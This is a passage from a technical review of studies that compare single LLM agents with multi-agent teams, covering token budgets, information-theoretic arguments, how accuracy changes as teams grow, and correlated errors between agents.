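Adding the example turned debate's lead of about four points into a slight lead for the single agent. On GSM8K, the example raised the single agent's accuracy from 69% to 83%. The remaining differences are too small to rank the methods, and CMD was still ahead by about six questions on the logic puzzles. But six agents talking for three rounds, which takes 18 calls, did no better on average than one call with the same example.

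### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same total limit on thinking tokens:

- In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, workers take them in order and pass on their results, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- In the subtask team, workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
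- In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all receive the whole question.
- In the debate team, two agents answer and criticize each other, and a judge picks an answer.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks an answer.

The agents in a team share the limit, so each of the four roles gets 250 tokens when the limit is 1,000. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each requires several connected facts, such as a novel's author, the author's birthplace and that town's mayor. Tran and Kiela used only the MuSiQue questions that require four such facts. The prompts contained no reference texts, so the models had to recall the facts, which helps explain the low scores.

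The table averages both tests and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking-token limit | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
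| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, at least one team beat the single agent with every model on both tests. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the best team shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000.

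The evidence is strongest against the sequential team. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 124 questions right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The single agent therefore led by 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2. With Qwen3, it led by 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. The paper's confidence intervals are less helpful because many are far narrower than a sample of this size allows, and a few don't contain the score they belong to.

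The overall averages also hide a large difference between the open models (Qwen3 and DeepSeek) and Gemini.

| Thinking-token limit | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, one agent | 26.3% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| Open models, debate | 28.4% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemini, one agent | 31.8% | 45.5% | 49.4% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemini, debate | 45.6% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 51.8% |

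With the open models, the single agent beat debate by three to five points at every limit above 100. With Gemini, debate did about as well as the single agent or slightly better at most limits. The claim that one agent is better therefore depends mainly on the results from the open models.

For those models, the comparison is most even at the 500-token limit, where Qwen3 used 474 thinking tokens alone and 500 in debate on FRAMES. At the 10,000-token limit, it used about 1,300 alone, 4,100 in debate and 5,600 in the ensemble. The ensemble scored 26.3% at that limit, the same as the single agent, but used about four times as many thinking tokens. The limit also excludes prompts and answers, so the text that agents pass to one another isn't counted. Including it would increase the teams' token use further.

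### Gemini didn't follow its budgets

Gemini's thinking budget is a guide rather than a strict limit. When Tran and Kiela set a budget of 100 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported usage was 84 tokens for the single agent and between 219 and 406 for the teams. On FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but the team used more than three times as many thinking tokens.

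The results at 500 tokens are harder to dismiss. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% as a single agent and 66.0% in both the sequential team and the debate. On MuSiQue, it scored 39.1% as a single agent and 43.5% in the debate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team beat the single agent by less than a percentage point on FRAMES, and the single agent beat every team on MuSiQue.

Whether the Pro teams thought more than the single agent on FRAMES depends on how one counts thinking tokens. By the interface's count, the sequential team used 354, the debate team 315 and the single agent 494. Tran and Kiela's estimates from the visible thinking text were 620, 687 and 373, respectively. The teams' lead could therefore come from their design or from extra thinking.

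Higher thinking budgets also didn't make a single Gemini agent write much more. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 354 visible thinking tokens with a budget of 1,000 and 359 with a budget of 10,000, although its reported token use rose from 637 to 1,687. Tran and Kiela therefore prompted the model to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. At the 10,000 limit, this raised the single agent's accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%, above all five teams. The same prompt lowered Qwen3's accuracy.

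In a separate test with no thinking limit, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue alone and 48.9% in the sequential team.

The wording of the questions also affected the scores. Tran and Kiela made one set of MuSiQue questions by swapping common phrases, such as "established" for "founded", and another by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each question completely. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 33.1% on the originals, 32.6% after the small changes and 35.8% after the full rewrite. Tran and Kiela suspect that the models had memorized some of the original questions. But memorization should make the original wording easier, so the rewrites may have been clearer. The single agent still beat the sequential team on every version.

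### Messages can't contain more than their source

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that a team passes on. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The argument runs as follows:

1. The team produces its messages from the context, so M = g(C), where g may involve random choices.
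2. Someone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from M. The three therefore form a chain, Y – C – M.
3. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that processing can't add information in such a chain. Therefore I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
4. The lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M, because a predictor that has C could write M itself and then do whatever M's reader would do.

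For example, suppose a question has four equally likely answers, A to D. The context shows that the answer is B, but a worker's message only narrows it down to A or B. The best possible predictor is always right if it reads the context and right half the time if it reads only the message.

The theorem is correct, but it describes ideal predictors. In the treasure chest problem, the question contains all the information needed to determine the answer, 595, so an ideal predictor would need neither a team nor thinking tokens. Real models benefit from thinking because it gives them more computation, which mutual information doesn't measure. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) makes the same point about a similar theorem. A limited model can improve by computing more on the same information, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. Experiments are needed to show whether a team or a single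 model that thinks for longer makes better use of a given number of tokens.

The argument also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team used to write its messages. In practice, the team and the single agent reason separately. If a worker recalls a birthplace that never came up in the single agent's reasoning, the worker's message isn't a function of the single agent's context, and the inequality doesn't apply. The MuSiQue results suggest that this happens. On the 72 questions that only the Gemini 2.5 Flash team answered correctly, the right answer appeared in the team's thinking 41.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single agent. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities.

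The theorem still usefully describes one way teams fail. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the right answer appeared in the team's thinking but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on nine of the 72 questions that only the team answered correctly.

### When a long context becomes a burden

Tran and Kiela make an exception for models that don't use their whole context well. If damage turns the context C into a poorer version, C′, the theorem guarantees that C contains at least as much information as either C′ or the messages M. It doesn't establish whether C′ or M contains more, so good messages could be more useful than a damaged context.

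To test this, they let Qwen3 think for up to 1,000 tokens on each MuSiQue question, corrupted the thinking text but not the question, and then had the model answer from the corrupted text.

| Change to the thinking text | One agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% replaced with random tokens | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced with random tokens | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced with random tokens | 20.0% | 22.5% |
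| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team led by a point or more only when 70% of the text was random or masked. With 70% random tokens, its lead was just 2.5 points, roughly two standard errors. At that level, the single agent scored the same as it had with 100 thinking tokens. The team's score barely fell, perhaps because the messages between its workers stayed readable.

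Random tokens also poorly represent how a real context gets worse. Irrelevant sentences are more realistic, and the single agent kept its lead with those. A stronger test would let the context grow naturally over a long task.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each step becomes more likely to fail as the context grows. A fresh agent starts without the long context, but some information is lost in the summary it receives. The paper illustrates this with a ledger in which an agent must process every transaction correctly. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is −log(1 − ε), and the losses add up to the negative logarithm of the chance that the whole task succeeds.

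In their example, the task takes 1,000 tokens to describe and each transaction adds 400. The loss per step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token of context, and each handoff adds 0.02. A fresh agent also has to read a 300-token summary. These values give the following chances of success:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.9% | 90.9% |
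| 10 | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 40.8% |

With six transactions, the handoff hurts accuracy more than it helps. With 50, the single agent almost always makes a mistake, while the team succeeds about 40% of the time.

The values in this example are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen measured both effects for a real model on a ledger task. From those measurements, they predicted that fresh agents would start to win at ten transactions. Fresh agents did win at 20, 50 and 100, and their success rates were within nine points of the predictions. They didn't test a ledger short enough for the single agent to win, so the crossover remains a prediction.

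A single agent can also get a fresh context by summarizing its work, discarding the details and continuing, with the same risk of losing information. Dividing the task well still matters. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) in which GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert divided up the work. Automatically designed teams failed on the same task.

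### Six teams with the same tools

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with one agent in a shared test system called BenchAgent. All seven setups used GPT-4.1 with the same tools, scoring and logging. GPT-4.1 has no setting for longer thinking, but the single agent could take up to 15 steps per task. The table shows averages over three runs on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, and also shows three of the benchmarks separately. AIME is a mathematics competition, and BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

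| | All questions | AIME | BBH | HumanEval | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 48.9% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 36.7% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.4% | 73.6% | 85.5% | 103,000 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 27.8% | 70.3% | 94.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 25.6% | 53.0% | 88.8% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 26.7% | 60.3% | 88.0% | 7,700 |
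| AutoGen | 67.9% | 17.8% | 66.8% | 61.1% | 11,600 |

In the October revision of *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts by an evolutionary search, beat the single agent by 3.05 points. The other five teams scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent. In the first version, from June, at most one team beat the single agent, and the other five scored 2.56 to 11.29 points below it.

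Almost two thirds of EvoAgent's overall gain came from BBH. If every benchmark counts equally, as in the June version, its lead falls to about 1.2 points. EvoAgent did worse than the single agent on mathematics, including AIME.

The systems had the same step limits but used different numbers of tokens. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many as the single agent, which may explain some of their lower scores. Too few tokens can't explain ChatEval's lower score, since it used more than four times as many as the single agent. On the 371 GSM8K problems where Fu and colleagues could read the first ChatEval agent's answer, the discussion made 36 right answers wrong and corrected only six wrong ones.

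On the 165 tool-use tasks in GAIA, however, the single agent scored 37.6% and Jarvis 46.7%. In a separate test, a Claude Code workflow that created its agents while working scored 66.7%, also with GPT-4.1. It used about 53,000 tokens per task, compared with 460,000 for the single agent.

This workflow ran in its own software with different execution limits, so the result doesn't show that creating agents caused the gain. It scored slightly lower than Jarvis on the easiest tasks (60.4% against 66.0%) but much higher on the hardest (69.2% against 19.2%). This adds to the doubt, because BenchAgent's limits may have held its systems back on long tasks. A fair test would also run a single agent in Claude Code. When Fu and colleagues repeated the BenchAgent comparison on GAIA with Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams.

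### Smaller gains with better models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, compared the gains earlier papers reported for ChatGPT teams with their own measurements for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns show the share of the single agent's mistakes that the team eliminated.

| | ChatGPT, one agent → team | Gemini, one agent → team | Mistakes eliminated, ChatGPT | Mistakes eliminated, Gemini |
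|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% | 31% |
| MBPP | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% | 6% |
| GSM8K | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% | 13% |

Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%, but that explains only part of the change, since the Gemini teams also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Some of the change may also come from the software. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original MBPP result, so they rewrote the prompts and removed one of the three agents.

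AIME was an exception. Debate raised Gemini's accuracy from 25.0% to 38.3%, but used about 81,000 tokens per problem instead of 4,000. Gao and colleagues didn't give a single agent 20 times as many tokens, so the gain could have come from the extra computation.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, suggest that weaker models benefit more from teams because irrelevant text distracts them more. A short message from one agent to another leaves that text out, but it may also leave out something a stronger model could have used. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, one agent finds an object and tells another where it is. The team beat an ordinary single agent by 54.5% to 36.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 55.2% to 50.7% with GPT-4o-mini. With the stronger Qwen3.5-27B, the team scored 89.5% and the single agent 90.3%.

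The loss can be much larger when a short message can't hold everything that later agents need. In a travel-planning test where the whole itinerary had to satisfy strict constraints, Yu and colleagues compared a team that passed on summaries with an agent that followed the same plan but kept the full context. The team scored 16.1 points higher than the agent with GPT-4o-mini but 23.3 points lower with Qwen3.5-27B. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) extends the question to teams that use tools.

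Newer models can still gain a lot from a team on some tasks. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), teams built from the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 averaged 89.1% on a navigation puzzle, while one call to the full model scored 10.0%. But a single call is the weakest baseline, and the full model didn't get the same amount of computation as the teams.

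## Accuracy measured as the number of agents grows

Most of the teams described so far had between two and ten agents, so it is unclear whether larger teams would do better. Several studies have run one system at different sizes and plotted its accuracy against the number of agents. In some, accuracy rises and then levels off, and in others it hardly changes. A few curves rise and then fall, and one is S-shaped, with accuracy improving slowly at first and then faster. The model and the task explain some of the differences. Others probably come from factors that changed with team size, such as the number of model calls and the amount of text each agent had to read.

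### Debates with up to ten agents

Accuracy with Agent Forest's voting rose quickly at first as the number of agents grew, then levelled off. Debates sometimes follow a similar pattern, though few studies have tested them with as many agents. In Du and colleagues' two-round arithmetic debates, accuracy rose from 67.0% with one agent to 81.8% with three, and kept rising up to seven.

The number of calls also rose with team size, from six for a team of three to 14 for a team of seven. Teams of five or more read summaries instead of full solutions, which may account for some of their lead.

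In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of debate with newer models and 500 questions per test. The MathVista test consists of mathematical questions about images.

| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 55.8% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Li, Duan and colleagues conclude that more agents generally help. But the total gains are 3.2 and 3.6 points, or 16 and 18 questions, and each score has a 95% margin of error of about four points. On MathVista, five agents did no better than two, so the whole gain depends on the score for six. On MATH, adding debaters brought accuracy up to about that of a vote over five independent answers, which scored 56.8%. The debates that matched it had five and six agents and took 10 and 12 calls, compared with five for the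 vote.

Other studies of debate also report mixed results. *L-MAD* (2026) found that accuracy in legal reasoning tended to rise modestly with more agents but declined with more rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) tested three to ten agents with a method that hides some earlier answers from them. As the number of agents grew, accuracy rose for two 7-billion-parameter models but fell for a third, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, apparently because its outputs grew too long. With GPT-4o on 60 GPQA Diamond questions, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that debate usually helped, but the gain didn't increase steadily with team size.

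*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* lists several older studies in which accuracy peaked at three or four agents, one in which it improved with up to eight agents, and one in which it dropped significantly between five and ten. The most accurate debate in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments also had four agents. The review notes that many studies give no standard errors, so some of these peaks may be noise.

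### Terminal tasks with one to seven agents

Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computing tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They enlarged the team by adding roles:

- One agent does the whole task.
- With three agents, a solver does the task, a tester can send it back, and a summarizer reports the result.
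- With five, an explorer first examines the system, and an approver makes a final check.
- With seven, a planner divides the work, and a refiner improves the solution after testing.

A task counts as solved only if the result passes all of its tests, so the table also gives the share of individual tests passed.

| | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, tasks solved | 29.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
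| GPT-5-mini, individual tests passed | 51.4% | 53.0% | 54.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, tasks solved | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of agents grew, while the weaker GPT-5-nano's stayed flat. Most of GPT-5-mini's gain came from going from one agent to three, which added about four solved tasks per run. Going from three to five added less than one. The share of individual tests passed varied by only three percentage points, so the teams differed mostly in how often they finished a task completely.

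Terminal-Bench stops an agent that exceeds a task's time limit. With GPT-5-mini, this happened about three times per run for the single agent and 50 times for the team of seven, so the fall in accuracy at seven agents probably doesn't mean that the larger team reasoned worse. Repeating the runs with longer time limits would show how much of the fall timeouts caused.

In 70% of GPT-5-mini's five-agent trials, no agent, including the extra reviewers, sent work back to an earlier one. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents tend to accept earlier agents' interpretation of a task, and recommend telling reviewers to challenge it.

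The paper's main conclusion is that a team needs a sufficiently capable model. The two curves fit this, but two models are too few to establish a threshold. The choice of model mattered more than the team size. Five agents using GPT-5.3-Codex solved 71.5% of the tasks, about twice as many as five using GPT-5-mini.

### A long conversation among up to eight agents

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple system called SIMAS. All agents run on the same model but have different personalities and areas of expertise. They speak in turn for three rounds, and each reads everything said so far. The first agent then writes the final answer.

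They tested one to eight agents on six MMLU subjects. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| | One agent | An intermediate size | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 58.8% | not given | 25.5% |
| Abstract algebra | 52.9% | 45.1% (three agents) | 25.5% |
| College computer science | 56.9% | 45.1% (six agents) | 27.5% |
| Philosophy | 94.1% | 60.8% (four agents) | 74.5% |

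The paper gives the loss of accuracy in logical subjects as 27.45%, meaning percentage points. The figure comes from abstract algebra, where the team's accuracy fell by about half, from 52.94% to 25.49%. Its accuracy in formal logic fell further, by 33.33 points.

One transcript shows how this can happen. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x divisible by 5. The answer is 0 and 4. The agents checked 0 and 1 correctly, but one of them evaluated a different polynomial at 2. No agent noticed, and none checked 3 or 4. In the last round, an agent declared that 0 was the only solution, and the others thanked one another without correcting it.

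Li, Gu and colleagues summarize their results as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as the number of agents grows. Three features of the evidence make this pattern less certain than the summary suggests.

The pattern applies only to "sufficiently driven" teams, meaning that at least two team sizes match or beat the single agent. Unless there are ties, this condition guarantees that the peak is at two or more agents. The logic results above don't show an inverted U, since one agent did better than eight and the published account describes mainly a decline.

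The test was also very small, with only 17 questions per subject. Every team answered each question three times, and one question was worth almost six percentage points. Random variation can easily produce a peak in such data. If team size made no difference, the highest of the eight scores would still fall between two and seven agents 75% of the time. The paper gives two best sizes for Llama-3.1-70B on college physics, four agents in one place and seven in another.

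To find out whether long contexts caused the decline, Li, Gu and colleagues added neutral filler so that every team's context had the same length. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. They conclude that difficulty coordinating caused the decline, not the length of the context. But the fall from four agents to eight was a difference of four answers out of 51. The experiment also can't rule out that long contexts reduce accuracy, because every padded team had one.

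The cost of this design is much clearer than its effect on accuracy. With n agents and three rounds, SIMAS makes M = 3n + 1 calls, including the one for the final answer. If the question takes q tokens and each response takes s, the total input is

Mq + sM(M − 1)/2.

For a 60-token question and 200-token responses, four agents make 13 calls and read 16,380 tokens, while eight make 25 calls and read 61,500. The number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team almost quadruples it.

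### MacNet's S-shaped curve

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports the most optimistic result about large teams. Its "collaborative scaling law" describes how the quality of MacNet's work changed as the number of nodes doubled repeatedly from 1 to 64. All of the agents used GPT-3.5. The fitted curve is a logistic function,

f(|V|) = γ / (1 + exp(−β(log|V| − α))) + δ,

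where |V| is the number of nodes. Quality starts near δ and can rise by at most γ. The midpoint of the rise is where log|V| equals α, and β determines how steep it is. Each layout of the graph has its own four values.

For example, suppose δ is 50, γ is 15, β is 2 and the midpoint is at eight nodes. With natural logarithms, the formula gives these illustrative values:

| Nodes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
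|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

Going from 8 nodes to 16 adds 4.5 points, while going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.7. The slow start looks long because each step along the horizontal axis doubles the number of nodes. On a linear axis, it would cover only the first few nodes, or disappear if β were 1 or less.

Qian, Xie and colleagues recommend about 16 nodes and report that most layouts stopped improving at around a hundred agents. These figures are compatible because MacNet's agent count includes a critic on every edge as well as the agent at each node. A fully connected graph of 16 nodes has 120 edges, so it has 136 agents. A fully connected graph of 64 nodes has 2,080 agents, which is how MacNet passes a thousand, while a chain of 64 nodes has only 127. The study shows that a system with over a thousand agents can run, but not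 that the last thousand improved the result.

The proposed explanation is that more critics raise more kinds of problems. In software tasks, the agents discussed about a dozen kinds in graphs of up to eight nodes, and dozens in larger ones. Suppose a fully connected graph has one critic per edge, and each critic has a 1% chance of raising a particular rare point. The chance that at least one raises it is 6% with four nodes, 25% with eight, 70% with 16 and 99% with 32. This chance follows the same pattern of a slow start, rapid rise and levelling off. But the calculation covers only whether a point is raised, and the revised work improves only if the point is also right and the actor handles it well.

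A rise in the quality score could reflect fuller answers as well as more correct ones. The score is the average over the same four tests as in the comparison of layouts, and the software and writing scores are composites. Between 1 and 16 nodes, the length of the work increased about 7.5 times, and Qian, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that longer work does better on measures that are sensitive to length.

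In a comparison with MacNet, voting with the same number of calls improved performance by only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents. This baseline may have been unusually weak, since Agent Forest, another voting method, had gained 11 points on MMLU with GPT-3.5 and 40 agents. A good fit is also weak evidence for the scaling law, because a curve with four adjustable values can fit seven team sizes quite easily. Newer models may behave differently, because they make fewer mistakes for critics to find.

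### Networks of 100 agents

In the studies so far, the question stays the same as the team grows. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, instead gave agents problems about their own network, so each added agent also made the problem larger. An agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours. There are five tasks:

- All agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- The agents elect exactly one leader.
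- Each agent picks a group that none of its neighbours has picked.
- Neighbours pair up until no more pairs are possible.
- The agents choose coordinators so that every connection involves at least one, with no coordinator to spare.

Grötschla and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 80% of the problems, while Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 26%. Scores generally fell as the networks grew. They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and its success rate fell steadily to almost zero.

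The scoring rule makes some decline inevitable as networks grow. A network succeeds only if the combined result is completely correct, so one agent's mistake can make the whole network fail, and the near-zero scores don't mean that most agents failed. For example, if each agent independently has a 98% chance of doing its part correctly, a network of 20 succeeds 67% of the time and a network of 100 only 13% of the time.

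The transcripts contain real coordination failures, however. Some networks agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept false information, such as a neighbour's wrong assumption about the shape of the network. These results matter for jobs in which many agents have to keep their work consistent, but they give little indication of whether a hundred agents would answer an ordinary question better than ten.

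### What else changes with the number of agents

Each curve measures the combined effect of everything that changed with team size.

| | Largest team | Held fixed | Changed along with the number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 7 agents | Model, two rounds | Calls, reading, use of summaries |
| Li, Duan and colleagues | 6 agents | Model, two rounds | Calls, reading |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | 8 agents | Model, three rounds | Calls, reading, personalities |
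| Sander and colleagues | 7 agents | Model, tools, time limits | Calls, reading, roles, chances to send work back |
| Qian, Xie and colleagues | 64 nodes | Model, limit on exchanges per pair | Calls, critics, length of the work |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 100 agents | Model, scoring rule | Size of the problem, often the number of rounds |

These changes can push accuracy in opposite directions. More calls give a team more chances to find the right answer, but more reading can distract it. A flat curve could mean that neither has much effect or that they cancel out. A peak could be the point beyond which the extra reading lowers accuracy more than the extra answers raise it, in which case a shorter message format would move the peak.

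Most studies test ten agents or fewer, so even if accuracy is still rising at seven agents, we can infer little about teams of 50. If agents' mistakes are correlated, the answers they produce independently become redundant as the team grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts the practical limit at three to five self-correcting agents on easier tasks and about ten on harder ones.

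Choosing the best team size after seeing the test results exaggerates the benefit. If eight team sizes are equally accurate and each score has an independent standard error of two points, the highest score will be almost three points too high on average. Using the same questions for every size reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the size on one set of questions and reporting its accuracy on another.

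### How to isolate the number of agents

No experiment can vary the number of agents while keeping both the rounds and the total calls fixed, because the calls equal N × R. The solution is to repeat, at every size, the control that Bertalanič and Fortuna used for teams of ten, in which a second team revises its answers without communicating. The gap between the two teams,

D(N) = accuracy with communication − accuracy without communication,

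shows what communication contributes at size N. If both curves rise together, the extra attempts explain the improvement. If D(N) grows, larger teams really do get more out of working together.

Each agent should also read the same amount at every team size, for example two other solutions whether the team has three members or 33. The agents should have identical prompts, or draw their roles at random from the same pool at every size, so that a larger team doesn't also gain a new kind of specialist. Odd sizes such as 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 avoid most tied votes. Any time limit should be long enough for every team to finish.

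The experiment would need about 850 questions for a three-point gap in accuracy to stand out from sampling error at the usual 95% level, if exactly one of the two teams is right on 20% of the questions. Detecting a three-point change in that gap from one team size to another would take roughly twice as many, if the sampling errors at the two sizes are independent.

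## Correlated errors and the effective size of a team

If agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, each new agent adds less evidence than the one before. A team's effective size is the number of independent agents that would provide as much evidence as the team does. The further this falls below the actual number of agents, the more redundant the team is.

To calculate it, score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Suppose every agent is right with probability p, and the scores of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both are always right or wrong together. The average of N independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The average of N correlated agents is therefore as variable as the average of

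N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood.

| Correlation | 5 agents | 30 agents | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 3.57 | 7.69 | 10 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At ρ = 0.5, five agents count as 1.67, and another 25 add only 0.27.

### Shared difficulty and conformity

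Copies of a model that don't communicate answer any one question independently, but their scores over a whole test are correlated because some questions are hard for every copy. In the earlier two-part test, each copy is right with probability 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. If one copy gets a question right, the question is probably from the easier half, so a second copy is more likely to get it right too. The correlation is the variance of p between questions divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p is the probability of a right answer and p̄ is its average. Here that is 0.04 / 0.24, or one sixth, so the team's effective size can't exceed six, however many copies it has.

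Conformity is a separate source of correlation that begins when agents read one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both sources in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using the same three conditions as in their placebo experiment but with up to 30 agents. With 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation before any communication was already 0.957 on hard MMLU subjects and 0.923 on GPQA Diamond, so the copies were equivalent to less than 1.1 independent agents in both cases. The sampling temperature was only 0.4, and a higher one would probably have made the copies less alike.

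After two rounds of revision in a debate, the correlation was slightly lower than at the start, at 0.916 and 0.912. To isolate conformity, Bertalanič and Fortuna removed the part of the correlation that each question's difficulty in the first round could explain. On the MMLU questions, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 when agents saw only their own previous answers, and 0.04 when they read text about unrelated questions. On GPQA, it was 0.50 after debate and negative in the other two conditions. The copies clearly conformed during debate, but they were already so highly correlated at the start that conformity could do little to raise the overall correlation.

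### The Ringelmann law

In rope-pulling experiments published in 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulled less hard per person as their group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the name for a rule about how correlation changes with team size, ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

The value of β determines what happens as the team grows:

- If β = 0, the correlation stays the same and N_eff can't exceed 1/c.
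- If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^β / c.
- If β is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to N.

Their main measure of effective size is the variety of the agents' answers, calculated as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. A team that agrees completely scores 1, one split evenly between two answers scores 2, and 30 agents with 30 different answers score 30. The table shows this measure for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, along with the effective size the formula gives for the correlation in correctness.

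| | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MMLU, variety of answers | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Hard MMLU, correctness | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| GSM-Hard, variety of answers | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
| GSM-Hard, correctness | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| GPQA, variety of answers | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GPQA, correctness | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

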